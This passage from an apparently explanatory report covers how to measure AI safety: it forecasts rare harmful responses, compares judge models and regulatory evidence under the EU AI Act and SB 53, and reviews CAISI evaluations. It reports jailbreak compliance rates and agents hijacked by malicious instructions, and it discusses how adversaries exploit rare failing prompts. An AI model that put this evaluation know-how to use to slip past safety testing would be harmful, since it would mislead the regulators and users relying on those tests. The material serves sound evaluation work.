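4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in 100,000, say, will reach, and convert the score back to a probability.

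Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10⁴. Between the worst query in 100 and the worst in 1,000, the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line on this scale means that the exponent falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. For the worst query in 10,000, it is about 2.7, or a probability of one in 460. For the worst in 100,000, it is about 1.8, or one in 60. So even when every query in a test has only a small chance of causing a failure, the results can be used to predict that a larger set will contain a query that causes one fairly often.

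The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The line holds for many distributions once the sample reaches far enough into the tail, but a tester can't be sure that 1,000 queries reach that far.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues used AI-written requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the errors in the other 28 percent must have averaged a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the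 scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the straight line.

For most of these forecasts, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because that takes much less compute than collecting and judging responses. In a smaller experiment, they sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This was an easier test, because with at most 500 responses per query, the smallest nonzero probability they could observe was 0.2 percent. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

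The forecasts depend on queries in deployment coming from the same distribution as those in the test, so a change in what users ask can make a forecast wrong. The line is fitted to only ten points, which makes it sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test. The deployments in the experiments were at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas a popular chatbot receives billions of queries. The researchers think the line will extend that far, but they haven't shown it. The researchers also assume that people seeking harmful responses don't adapt their queries to the model, which is the least realistic assumption for deliberate misuse.

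### Average rates and determined adversaries

Jones and colleagues distinguish the highest elicitation probability among n queries from the chance of at least one failure when each query gets a single response. The second is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Two models with the same average failure rate can differ in how easily someone can deliberately get a harmful response. Suppose two models each receive the same million queries. The first has a one in a million chance of failing on each query, while the second always fails on one particular query and never on the others. Both have an average failure rate of one in a million, so a company whose customers have no wish to cause harm has little reason to prefer either. But someone who wants a harmful response and finds the query that makes the second model fail can get one every time. With the first model, the same person would have only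 a 0.1 percent chance of getting one in 1,000 queries.

An average failure rate weights each query by how often ordinary users send it, but an adversary sends almost only queries that work. In the invented pool, models A, B and C have different average rates, but each fails on 90 percent of the 20 very hard prompts, so all three are equally unsafe against an adversary who knows those prompts. Measuring the average more precisely, by random sampling or by weighting, would not show this.

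Repeated attempts widen the gap. Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter distinguishes success on one attempt from at least one success in K attempts, and shows that a 1 percent chance per attempt becomes 98 percent over 392 attempts. That calculation assumes the same chance for every prompt. If half the prompts had a 2 percent chance per attempt and the other half had none, the average for one attempt would still be 1 percent, but the average chance of at least one success in 392 attempts would be only 50 percent. Two tests with the same average rate per attempt can therefore differ by a factor of two in how often a persistent adversary succeeds at least once.

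A more useful result for deliberate misuse is the highest failure probability that skilled testers could find, along with the time, number of attempts and access they had. However, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure doesn't establish how often the failure occurs. Jones and colleagues add that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in practice, or miss real ones by covering the wrong inputs. If a team searches for a month and finds nothing, the 3/n rule doesn't apply, because its attempts were not a random sample of what adversaries will try.

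## How the choice of judge moves rates and rankings

Most of the calculations so far assume that the judge's labels are correct. But the judge is usually a language model, and it makes mistakes. The judge's instructions on what to count as harmful also differ between benchmarks.

### Five ways of scoring the same responses

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell separated the effect of the scoring from that of the prompts. They took five benchmarks that base their harm categories on AI providers' usage policies, and split each into a prompt set and a *scorer*, meaning the judge model with its instructions, scale and threshold. They tested 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three "abliterated" models modified to remove their tendency to refuse, and six that developers had trained further, for instance on finance or medicine. Each model responded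 once to each prompt, and all five scorers labelled every response, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer.

The table shows the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | Judge model | What it counts as harmful | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any kind of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific and convincing answer | About 45% |
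| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly everything on the other prompt sets, so the researchers left it out when they ranked the models.

A model's failure rate varied more when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed (median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed (9.9 points). The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models (p = 0.05), and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because the sample is small. Some of the models are also variants of others, so there are fewer than 13 independent cases.

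Rankings were more stable at the extremes than in the middle. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest models, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. In the middle, one finance model's rank varied by nine places, and the ranks of another finance model and a medical model each varied by six. Both the prompts and the scorers changed, so the choice of judge doesn't account for all of these shifts.

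The scorers disagreed most about borderline responses. For example, if a user asks how surveillance cameras could reveal private information, a model may answer in general terms. Some scorers count any substantial explanation as harmful, while others require usable detail. Some even flag refusals that explain the subject.

### Twelve instructions for one judge

Rewording the instructions can change the rates a lot even if the judge model stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had it use each one to judge the same set of responses, which six models gave to HarmBench's 400 requests. All 12 define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Under six of them, the judge checks a response claim by claim, and under the other six it gives one overall verdict.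 Within each group of six, three instructions cast the judge as a safety expert and three are neutral.

| Model | Claim by claim, expert, first wording | Overall verdict, expert, third wording | Range over all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 15.3% | 37.4% | 13.3–37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 22.1% | 7.9–26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.8% | 21.9% | 4.8–21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 3.9–17.7% |
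| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 5.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| MiniMax M2 | 2.6% | 0.5% | 0–4.2% |

Most of the variation in failure rates came from small changes in the wording of the judge's instructions. Two neutral instructions begin "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition" and "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level." DeepSeek V3's failure rate was 21.1 percent with the first and 35.1 percent with the second.

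The rankings were much steadier. Their agreement averaged 0.89 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two orders are identical. With six models, this means that two instructions disagreed on average about the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs. DeepSeek V3 always came last, but GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped places depending on the instruction, as did some other pairs with similar rates. Zhang also describes MiniMax M2's rank as the safest model as stable, although its order relative to GPT-4.1 depended on the instruction in about half of the random resamples of the requests.

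The failure rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points across the 12 instructions, compared with 5.4 points or less for every other category. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about 10 of the 12 points by which the six models' average rate varied. Zhang suggests that people can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The shared definition probably made this worse, because "actionable information" fits instructions for a weapon better than it fits song lyrics. The failure rate for harassment didn't vary, but the judge found no harmful responses in that category, so this isn't evidence that the label is reliable.

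Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which instruction is most accurate. In a second experiment with three judge models, GLM-5 flagged 14.2 percent of responses and Sonnet flagged 7.9 percent. This difference doesn't show that GLM-5 is stricter, because GLM-5 received only the third wording of each of the four types of instruction. Sonnet flagged about 17 percent with those four wordings in the first experiment.

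### False positives when harm is rare

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of safe responses that it flags by mistake. If both are the same for every model,

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, and a model responds harmfully once in 10,000 times. In a million responses, 100 are harmful, and the judge flags 90 of them along with about 5,000 safe ones. The measured rate is therefore about 0.51 percent, about 50 times the true rate. A model that responds harmfully three times as often has a measured rate of about 0.53 percent.

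The order is still correct but very hard to detect. With this judge, a tester would need about 1.2 million random responses from each model for the expected gap to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance, compared with roughly 38,000 with a perfect judge.

The same judge is fairly accurate on a hard-prompt set. In the earlier example, models A and B failed 10 and 40 percent of the discriminating prompts, and this judge would measure 9.5 and 36 percent. It overstates true rates below about 4.8 percent and understates higher ones. A developer who checks the judge only on hard prompts could therefore think it accurate enough for ordinary traffic, where most of its flags would be wrong.

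*HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2 percent of the entries in reference lists are faulty, about 24 of every 25 entries that GPT-5.1 flags when checking citations are false alarms. The ranking of citation checkers by detection rate or false-positive rate doesn't depend on how common faulty entries are.

Some safety benchmarks have much larger judge errors than the invented example. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, reports that its judge, a combination of several evaluators, flagged 37.9 percent of safe responses and missed 16.4 percent of hazardous ones. If those error rates held for every system, a perfectly safe system would have a measured hazard rate of 37.9 percent, and systems with true rates of 10 and 20 percent would have measured rates of about 42 and 47 percent. The benchmark's makers warn against treating the rates as precise. They grade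 each system against a fixed reference scored by the same judge, which removes some of the shared error, but they note that the error may differ between systems.

They accepted many false alarms to miss less harm. The consortium's general safety benchmark, *AILuminate* (2025), was also designed to minimise missed harm, because the models it tests rarely respond unsafely and the judge has to catch the few cases when they do. This is sensible for finding harmful responses, but when they are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured rate.

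Using one judge throughout doesn't remove the judge's errors. OpenAI's simulated deployments used the same judge for the forecast and the outcome, so a constant false-positive rate would inflate both and could make the forecast look more accurate than it was.

### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

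Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening for disease. In the example, with the inputs in percent, it gives (0.509 − 0.5) / (90 − 0.5) ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. This is correct only because the false-positive rate was known exactly.

In practice, people have to label a sample of responses to estimate the judge's false-positive rate. Suppose the judge flags 50 out of 10,000 responses that people labelled safe. In another sample of the same size, it could easily flag 43 or 57. With 43, the corrected rate would be 0.09 percent, nine times the true rate. With 57, it would be −0.07 percent, which is impossible.

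Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + r²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − r)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

Here p is the measured rate, r the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The judge labels n responses, and people label m₁ harmful and m₀ safe responses to check the judge. When harm is rare, r² is tiny, so uncertainty about the sensitivity adds little error. Running the judge on more responses shrinks only the first term. With m₀ = 10,000, the third term, which comes from uncertainty about the false-positive rate, alone gives a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points, eight times the true rate.

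Edwards and colleagues give a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3 percent, tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The correction lowers this to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. If none had, the corrected figure would have been 5.7 percent, and if two had, it would have been negative.

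Larger surveys had the same difficulty early in the Covid-19 pandemic. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* discusses an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. The test's estimated false-positive rate was 0.5 percent, as in the invented example, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.2 percent. One reanalysis could narrow the share of residents who had been infected only to between 0 and 2.1 percent. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, discuss a similar problem in a Spanish survey of 61,075 people. The usual correction gave a narrow interval because it treated the test's error rates as known, and allowing for uncertainty about them made the interval much wider.

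People could instead label a random sample of responses directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with using the same number of human labels to correct a judge. By its formula, correcting a judge that is right 90 percent of the time on both harmful and safe responses gives a more precise estimate than direct labelling only if the true rate is between about 17 and 83 percent. In the example with a rate of one in 10,000, people would need to label 40,000 random responses to get a standard error of half the true rate. The correction would need about 2.5 million human-labelled safe responses for the same precision.

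It is usually better to have people check the judge's flags and a random sample of the other responses, as in the earlier example of a developer's automatic filter. Here they would review about 5,090 flagged responses per million and remove the false positives from the estimate.

### When the judge changes the order

A judge with the same error rates for every model preserves the expected order as long as its sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate. Zhang's results show that a real judge's error rates can differ between models. Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 both had a measured rate of 3.9 percent with one judge instruction. If the judge's error rates had been the same for both models, their true rates would have been about equal, and so would their measured rates with any other instruction. But with the second instruction in the table above, the measured rates were 17.7 percent for Kimi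 K2.5 and 5.2 percent for GPT-4.1. The models' responses must have differed in some way that affected the judge, perhaps mostly on copyright requests.

The style of a response can change how often a judge errs. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. Human labels hardly changed. But when the responses became stories, HarmBench's judge missed 36 percent of the harmful ones, up from 12 percent, and its false-positive rate fell from 22 to 14 percent. Another judge, Llama Guard 3, missed slightly fewer of the harmful stories and wrongly flagged more of the safe ones.

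Suppose one model writes plainly and gives harmful responses 30 percent of the time, while another writes in a storytelling style and gives them 40 percent of the time. Given the error rates of HarmBench's judge on each style, the measured rates would be 42 percent for the plain model and 34 percent for the storytelling model. The storytelling model's true rate would have to exceed 56 percent before its measured rate was higher than the plain model's.

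At low rates, a much smaller difference in the judge's error rates can reverse a ranking. Even ranking the models therefore requires a judge with almost the same error rates for each. For the two models with true rates of one and three in 10,000, the safer model gets the higher measured rate if the judge's false-positive rate is 0.52 percent for it and 0.50 percent for the other. A tester would struggle to detect that difference, which is two false alarms in 10,000 safe responses.

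The correction can widen a gap that already points the wrong way if the tester uses the same pair of error rates for both models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. After a correction with shared error rates, Gemma appeared 33 points worse. With separate error rates for each model, the estimated gap was close to zero, but its interval was more than 100 points wide. A different correction, which starts from human labels on each model's own responses and uses the judge to refine them, put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. This judge was unusually bad at marking Gemma's answers, and the task wasn't about safety, but a safety tester who uses error rates measured on another model runs the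 same risk.

Judges may also favour models related to them. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models chose the better of two responses to general requests. Each family's responses got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge in the same family than from the other judges. This may be partly because judges found text from their own family easier to predict. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, looked for the same bias in its failure rates and found no strong pattern. Choosing the better of two acceptable answers probably depends more on taste than deciding whether a response is unsafe for a child. Zhang's main experiment can't show whether judges have this bias, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only judge and also one of the six models it judged.

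## What regulators, deployers and laboratories need to know

A company choosing between two chatbots may not mind if the judge is too strict, as long as it is equally strict with both. But this is a serious problem for a regulator who wants to know whether either chatbot is safe enough to sell, because an overly strict judge overstates the risk of both.

The EU AI Act's rules for advanced AI models call for both kinds of evidence, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

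Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. The code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) applies only to the most advanced models. Following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can still question a company that follows it fully.

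### Risk estimates, tiers and safety margins

The chapter covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that the most capable models make possible. Every signatory must assess four of them: loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.

| Requirement | What the company has to show | Evidence that could support it |
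|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | How probable and how severe the harm is | A rate from sampled or weighted use for common harms, and a model of how an attack might unfold for rare ones |
| Risk tier | Whether the model has reached a stated level of capability | Tasks that are informative near the boundary, plus the score that marks the boundary |
| Acceptance | That the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | The estimate and the tier result, with the likely error in each |
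| "Similarly safe or safer" status | That the model is no riskier than an assessed one | Both models' results on the same tasks, and a limit on how much worse the new one could be |

A ranking can't supply the first three. However, the code allows a company to express its risk estimate either as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or as a word such as "moderate". Suppose a company estimates a 1 to 5 percent chance per year of damage between €10 million and €100 million. The expected loss is then between €100,000 and €5 million a year. The AI Office can compare that range with what happens later, which it can't do with "moderate".

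Companies set their own tiers, but they have to define them by what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. In an invented example for biological weapons, a model in a lower tier might help a trained biologist find errors in a procedure, and a model in a higher tier might guide a novice through the whole procedure. Once someone has worked out which test score corresponds to the boundary between two tiers, the tester can concentrate on tasks near that boundary, as with a pass mark in education.

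The safety margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, including errors found in similar past assessments. If a company sets a tier's boundary at 50 percent of a set of tasks, and outside testers with better tools have previously raised its models' scores by up to 15 percentage points, it could treat 35 percent as the boundary. OpenAI's record of forecasts and later outcomes could support a similar margin for everyday harms, but no company has such a record for catastrophes.

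The code also requires "external validity", meaning that test results are a usable guide to behaviour outside the test. A company can demonstrate this by documenting how the test differs from real use. It doesn't have to draw prompts from real use or state a target distribution, so a set of hard prompts might well qualify if the company honestly describes how it differs from real use.

A company's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what kind of test was run, but too few to check the judge's labels reliably. If the judge had mislabelled a tenth of the responses, there would still be a 59 percent chance that all five samples were labelled correctly.

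### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Under Appendix 2 of the *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute's online copy), a company that shows its new model is similarly safe to a "safe reference model", or safer, no longer needs to use independent outside evaluators, update its report every six months or publish a summary of it.

To qualify, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The company must not know of any other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

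A low score is good in this comparison because the benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how often it refuses. For this purpose, WMDP, the test of knowledge about biological weapons, correctly ranks the least knowledgeable models as the safest.

Comparing a new model with a reference model requires some margin of error, because a new model that is exactly as capable as the reference has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. On ten independent benchmarks, it has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of them. But if a company merely finds "no significant difference", its test could have been too small to detect a real increase.

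Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than an existing one. They use a *non-inferiority test*, in which they state the largest difference that wouldn't matter and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Suppose both models solve 60 percent of 200 tasks, and on 40 of them one model succeeds and the other fails. The standard error of the difference is 3.2 points, so the company can rule out only an increase of more than about 5 points. With the same scores and share of disagreements, it would need about 5,400 tasks to rule out an increase of more than 1 point.

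Choosing tasks whose difficulty is close to the reference model's ability would reduce that number, so a short test built with item response theory suits this provision better than it suits any other in the code. The company would have to state the permitted increase on the ability scale, because choosing tasks this way also changes how many percentage points a given increase in ability adds to the score.

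The value of a comparison depends on the reference model. A reference model can qualify by going through the full assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the code came out in July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A model found to be "no riskier than the reference" may therefore have been compared with a model that nobody assessed under the code.

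The text is also unclear about whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was similar to a reference model can become the next reference. If it can, and each new model scores 1 point above the last, the tenth could score 10 points above the original reference despite skipping parts of the assessment. Comparing every new model with the original reference would prevent this.

### What Article 55 and SB 53 leave open

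The code adds detail to Article 55 of the AI Act. The article requires providers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It does not specify a failure rate, a set of prompts or a level of confidence.

California's SB 53, from 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It sets no numerical threshold for probability, requiring only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and it lets the developer choose the tests.

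In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell argue that laws create a measurement problem when they require an evaluation without specifying what counts as valid evidence, because developers keep a lot of discretion over the prompts, the judge and the threshold. Martino Lena similarly objects that what counts as "safe" still depends partly on providers' own criteria.

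Benchmarks go out of date too fast to be worth writing into law. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but a benchmark can stop separating the best models sooner than that. A regulator could instead specify the kind of evidence companies must provide, such as an upper confidence limit whenever they claim that a rate is below a threshold.

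### Ratios in a government comparison

Governments also run evaluations of their own, and some of these report mainly comparisons. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives these results:

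- Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the US frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the US models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

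These results are good reasons to prefer the US models in a product that reads email from strangers. The gap in the second result is so wide that a different judge would probably not reverse it.

The ratios are much less useful for predicting how much harm either country's models will do. "Twelve times as likely" could mean 60 percent against 5 percent, or 1.2 against 0.1. Suppose a company's agent reads a million documents a month, ten of which contain a malicious instruction. In the first case, the company should expect about six hijackings a month with the DeepSeek model and one every two months with a US model. In the second, it should expect about one every eight months and one every eight years.

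A ratio also depends on how hard the test is. If the jailbreak had worked on half of the requests to the US models, the largest possible ratio would have been two. Without a jailbreak, both rates would probably have been lower, and the ratio could have been almost any size. Even the 8 percent rate isn't obviously acceptable, given that the requests were overtly malicious and the jailbreak was common.

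Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said CAISI's report was clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI was more careful. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, CAISI said that including models in the report doesn't "assert their superiority over any other model" and warned that the measurements have known limitations.

CAISI's later work avoids some of these problems. For its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI committed to a set of capability benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones with the widest gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses item response theory to place models on a single capability scale. A 400-point gain on this scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise its success rate on a set of similar tasks from 50 to 91 percent. CAISI also translates the results into dates. It found that GLM-5.2,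 a Chinese model from June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. This comparison helps describe a race between countries, but it doesn't measure how dangerous either model is.

The safeguards tests in the same assessment are small. One used 30 malicious requests about hacking, so even a model that refused all of them could still comply with almost 10 percent of such requests in the long run. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose.

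CAISI calls its safeguards results a lower bound because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its tendency to refuse. The results are a reasonable lower bound on what a determined person could get out of the model, but not on the harm rate in ordinary use.

### A company with two million messages a month

In the earlier worked example, a website with two million messages a month would get about 54 harmful responses from model A and 102 from model B. If the two models cost the same and are equally useful, the website's owner needs only their safety ranking to choose A.

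If B costs $2,000 a month less, the ranking is no longer enough to choose between them. Choosing A avoids 48 harmful responses a month, at about $42 each, which many companies would gladly pay. But if 99 percent of risky requests were easy ones, as in the second version of the example, A would avoid only about five a month, at more than $400 each. The company might then do better to choose B and spend the savings elsewhere.

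Deciding whether to deploy either model requires an estimate of its absolute risk. Suppose the managers will accept at most 100 harmful responses a month. If one message in 1,000 is a risky request, as these figures assume, A passes and B just fails. If the rate is three in 1,000, the totals are about 161 for A and 305 for B, so both fail. If it is one in 3,000, the totals are about 18 and 34, so both pass. A is safer than B at all three rates.

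The company also needs several absolute rates to decide how many reviewers to hire. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of safe ones. It will produce about 10,000 false alarms a month with either model. At two minutes per flag, reviewers will spend about 335 hours a month checking flags. Each genuine case then takes another three hours of follow-up, which adds about 146 hours a month for A and 275 for B. At 130 working hours per reviewer, the company needs four reviewers for A and five for B. If it had used the failure rates on the 80 selected prompts, which implied 200 harmful responses for A and 800 for B, it would have hired seven reviewers for A or 20 for B.

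The company can estimate the level of risk for its own users without a huge test. If it used only random messages, it would need about 60,000 without a single failure to show that A produces fewer than 100 harmful responses a month, and A would have only a 20 percent chance of passing. It would be better to pick out the roughly 2,000 risky requests in a month, run both models on all of them, and have people label the 4,000 responses. The estimates would then be 54 and 102, with standard errors of about 7 and 10. The company would also have to check a random sample of the remaining messages, in case its method for finding risky requests had missed some.

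### Regressions, training methods and release thresholds

A laboratory that has trained a new version of a model first wants to know whether anything has gotten worse. It should run both versions on the same prompts, including many that the old version handles safely, because a fault like model C's appears only on easy prompts.

False alarms do little harm at this stage because the laboratory can test again with new prompts. If it checks 20 independent categories at the usual 5 percent threshold and nothing has changed, it has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. It may still want a looser threshold, such as the 10 percent OpenAI used for GPT-5.6, because missing a real regression is worse than repeating a test.

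Choosing between two training methods also requires only a ranking, but the ranking has to hold for the methods, not just for the two models they happened to produce. Training involves chance, so the same method can produce models with different failure rates. If the failure rate has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across runs of each method, comparing the methods using one model from each gives a standard error of at least 2.8 points, however many prompts the laboratory uses. Five runs of each method reduce the run-to-run part of this error to about 1.3 points. Repeated runs are usually too expensive for large models, so laboratories have to test methods on small ones and hope that the ranking holds for large ones.

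The winning method's score tends to underestimate its true failure rate. Suppose a laboratory compares ten equally good methods, each with a true failure rate of 5 percent, on separate random sets of 400 prompts. By luck, the lowest measured failure rate will be about 3.3 percent on average. The laboratory loses nothing by picking that method, but it would be wrong to report 3.3 percent as the method's failure rate. To estimate that rate, it needs to test the method on new prompts.

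A release threshold is an absolute standard, and the laboratory has to show with some confidence that the model's rate of harmful responses is below it. Suppose the threshold is five harmful responses per 100,000, and the laboratory finds seven in a random sample of 200,000. The estimate is 3.5 per 100,000, but the 95 percent upper limit is 6.6, so the laboratory hasn't yet shown that the model meets the standard. Finding 28 in a sample of 800,000 would give the same estimate with an upper limit of 4.8, which is below the threshold.

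### Risk relative to models already available

Some rules judge a model against what people can already get elsewhere. The EU code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because thieves would gain little by stealing it. Each stronger open model widens the exemption, and GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest when it came out. But overall capability may be the wrong thing to compare, because a model can be weaker than GLM-5.2 in general and better at one dangerous task.

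Laboratories have written similar clauses into their own safety frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets the frameworks of several companies beside the EU code, in the versions of November 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so what follows describes those versions:

- **OpenAI** (April 2025) asked whether a model gave novices meaningful help towards a biological threat compared with the tools available in 2021. A separate clause let OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
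- **Anthropic** (May 2025) said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the overall level of risk.
- **Meta** (July 2025) based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.

A new model's measured effect can depend heavily on the baseline. In an invented experiment, novices attempt a difficult laboratory task. With only a search engine, 20 percent complete it, compared with 45 percent using the best existing AI model and 50 percent using the new one. The new model therefore adds 5 percentage points over the best existing model and 30 over a search engine. OpenAI's 2021 baseline would give a figure close to 30, while Meta's test would probably give one closer to 5. SB 53 excludes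 risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model of this general kind, so its baseline, like OpenAI's, is closer to the search engine.

The argument for the moving baseline is serious. Once a dangerous capability is freely available, one company's refusal to provide it prevents little harm and may greatly hinder legitimate researchers. But every company can make this argument at once. If one company releases an unprotected model and four others lower their safeguards in response, each of the four can truthfully say that it added little risk. If the first company then fixes its model, the other four still provide the capability. A fixed baseline avoids this problem and keeps the total risk visible.

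### How far a ranking can go

Rankings are cheap to produce because a handful of prompts can be enough, and they usually change less than failure rates do when someone rewords the judge's instructions. Buyers can also use a ranking without traffic data, which most don't have before they deploy a model. For a company that is going to use some chatbot regardless, a good ranking may be all the evidence worth paying for.

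Rankings are least stable in the middle of the list, where a buyer is more likely to need fine distinctions. A more basic problem is that the safest model on a list may still be unacceptable. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably more robust against hijacking than other open models, but the same model never refused to develop attacks on software. A school that wanted a chatbot for ten-year-olds could rank every product on the market correctly and still be right to buy none of them. Rankings also don't account for how many people use each model.

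A ranking is enough when someone has to pick one of several options that cost about the same and are all already known to be acceptable, but regulators are rarely in that position.

### Rare catastrophic misuse

For a harm such as a biological attack, neither a ranking nor a harm rate is enough, because an average over ordinary users is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get. Experience doesn't help much either, since two years without a catastrophe show only, with 95 percent confidence, that the monthly probability is below about 12 percent.

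A rough estimate needs several factors that no benchmark measures:

extra attacks per year = serious attempts × share that get past the safeguards × increase in the chance of success

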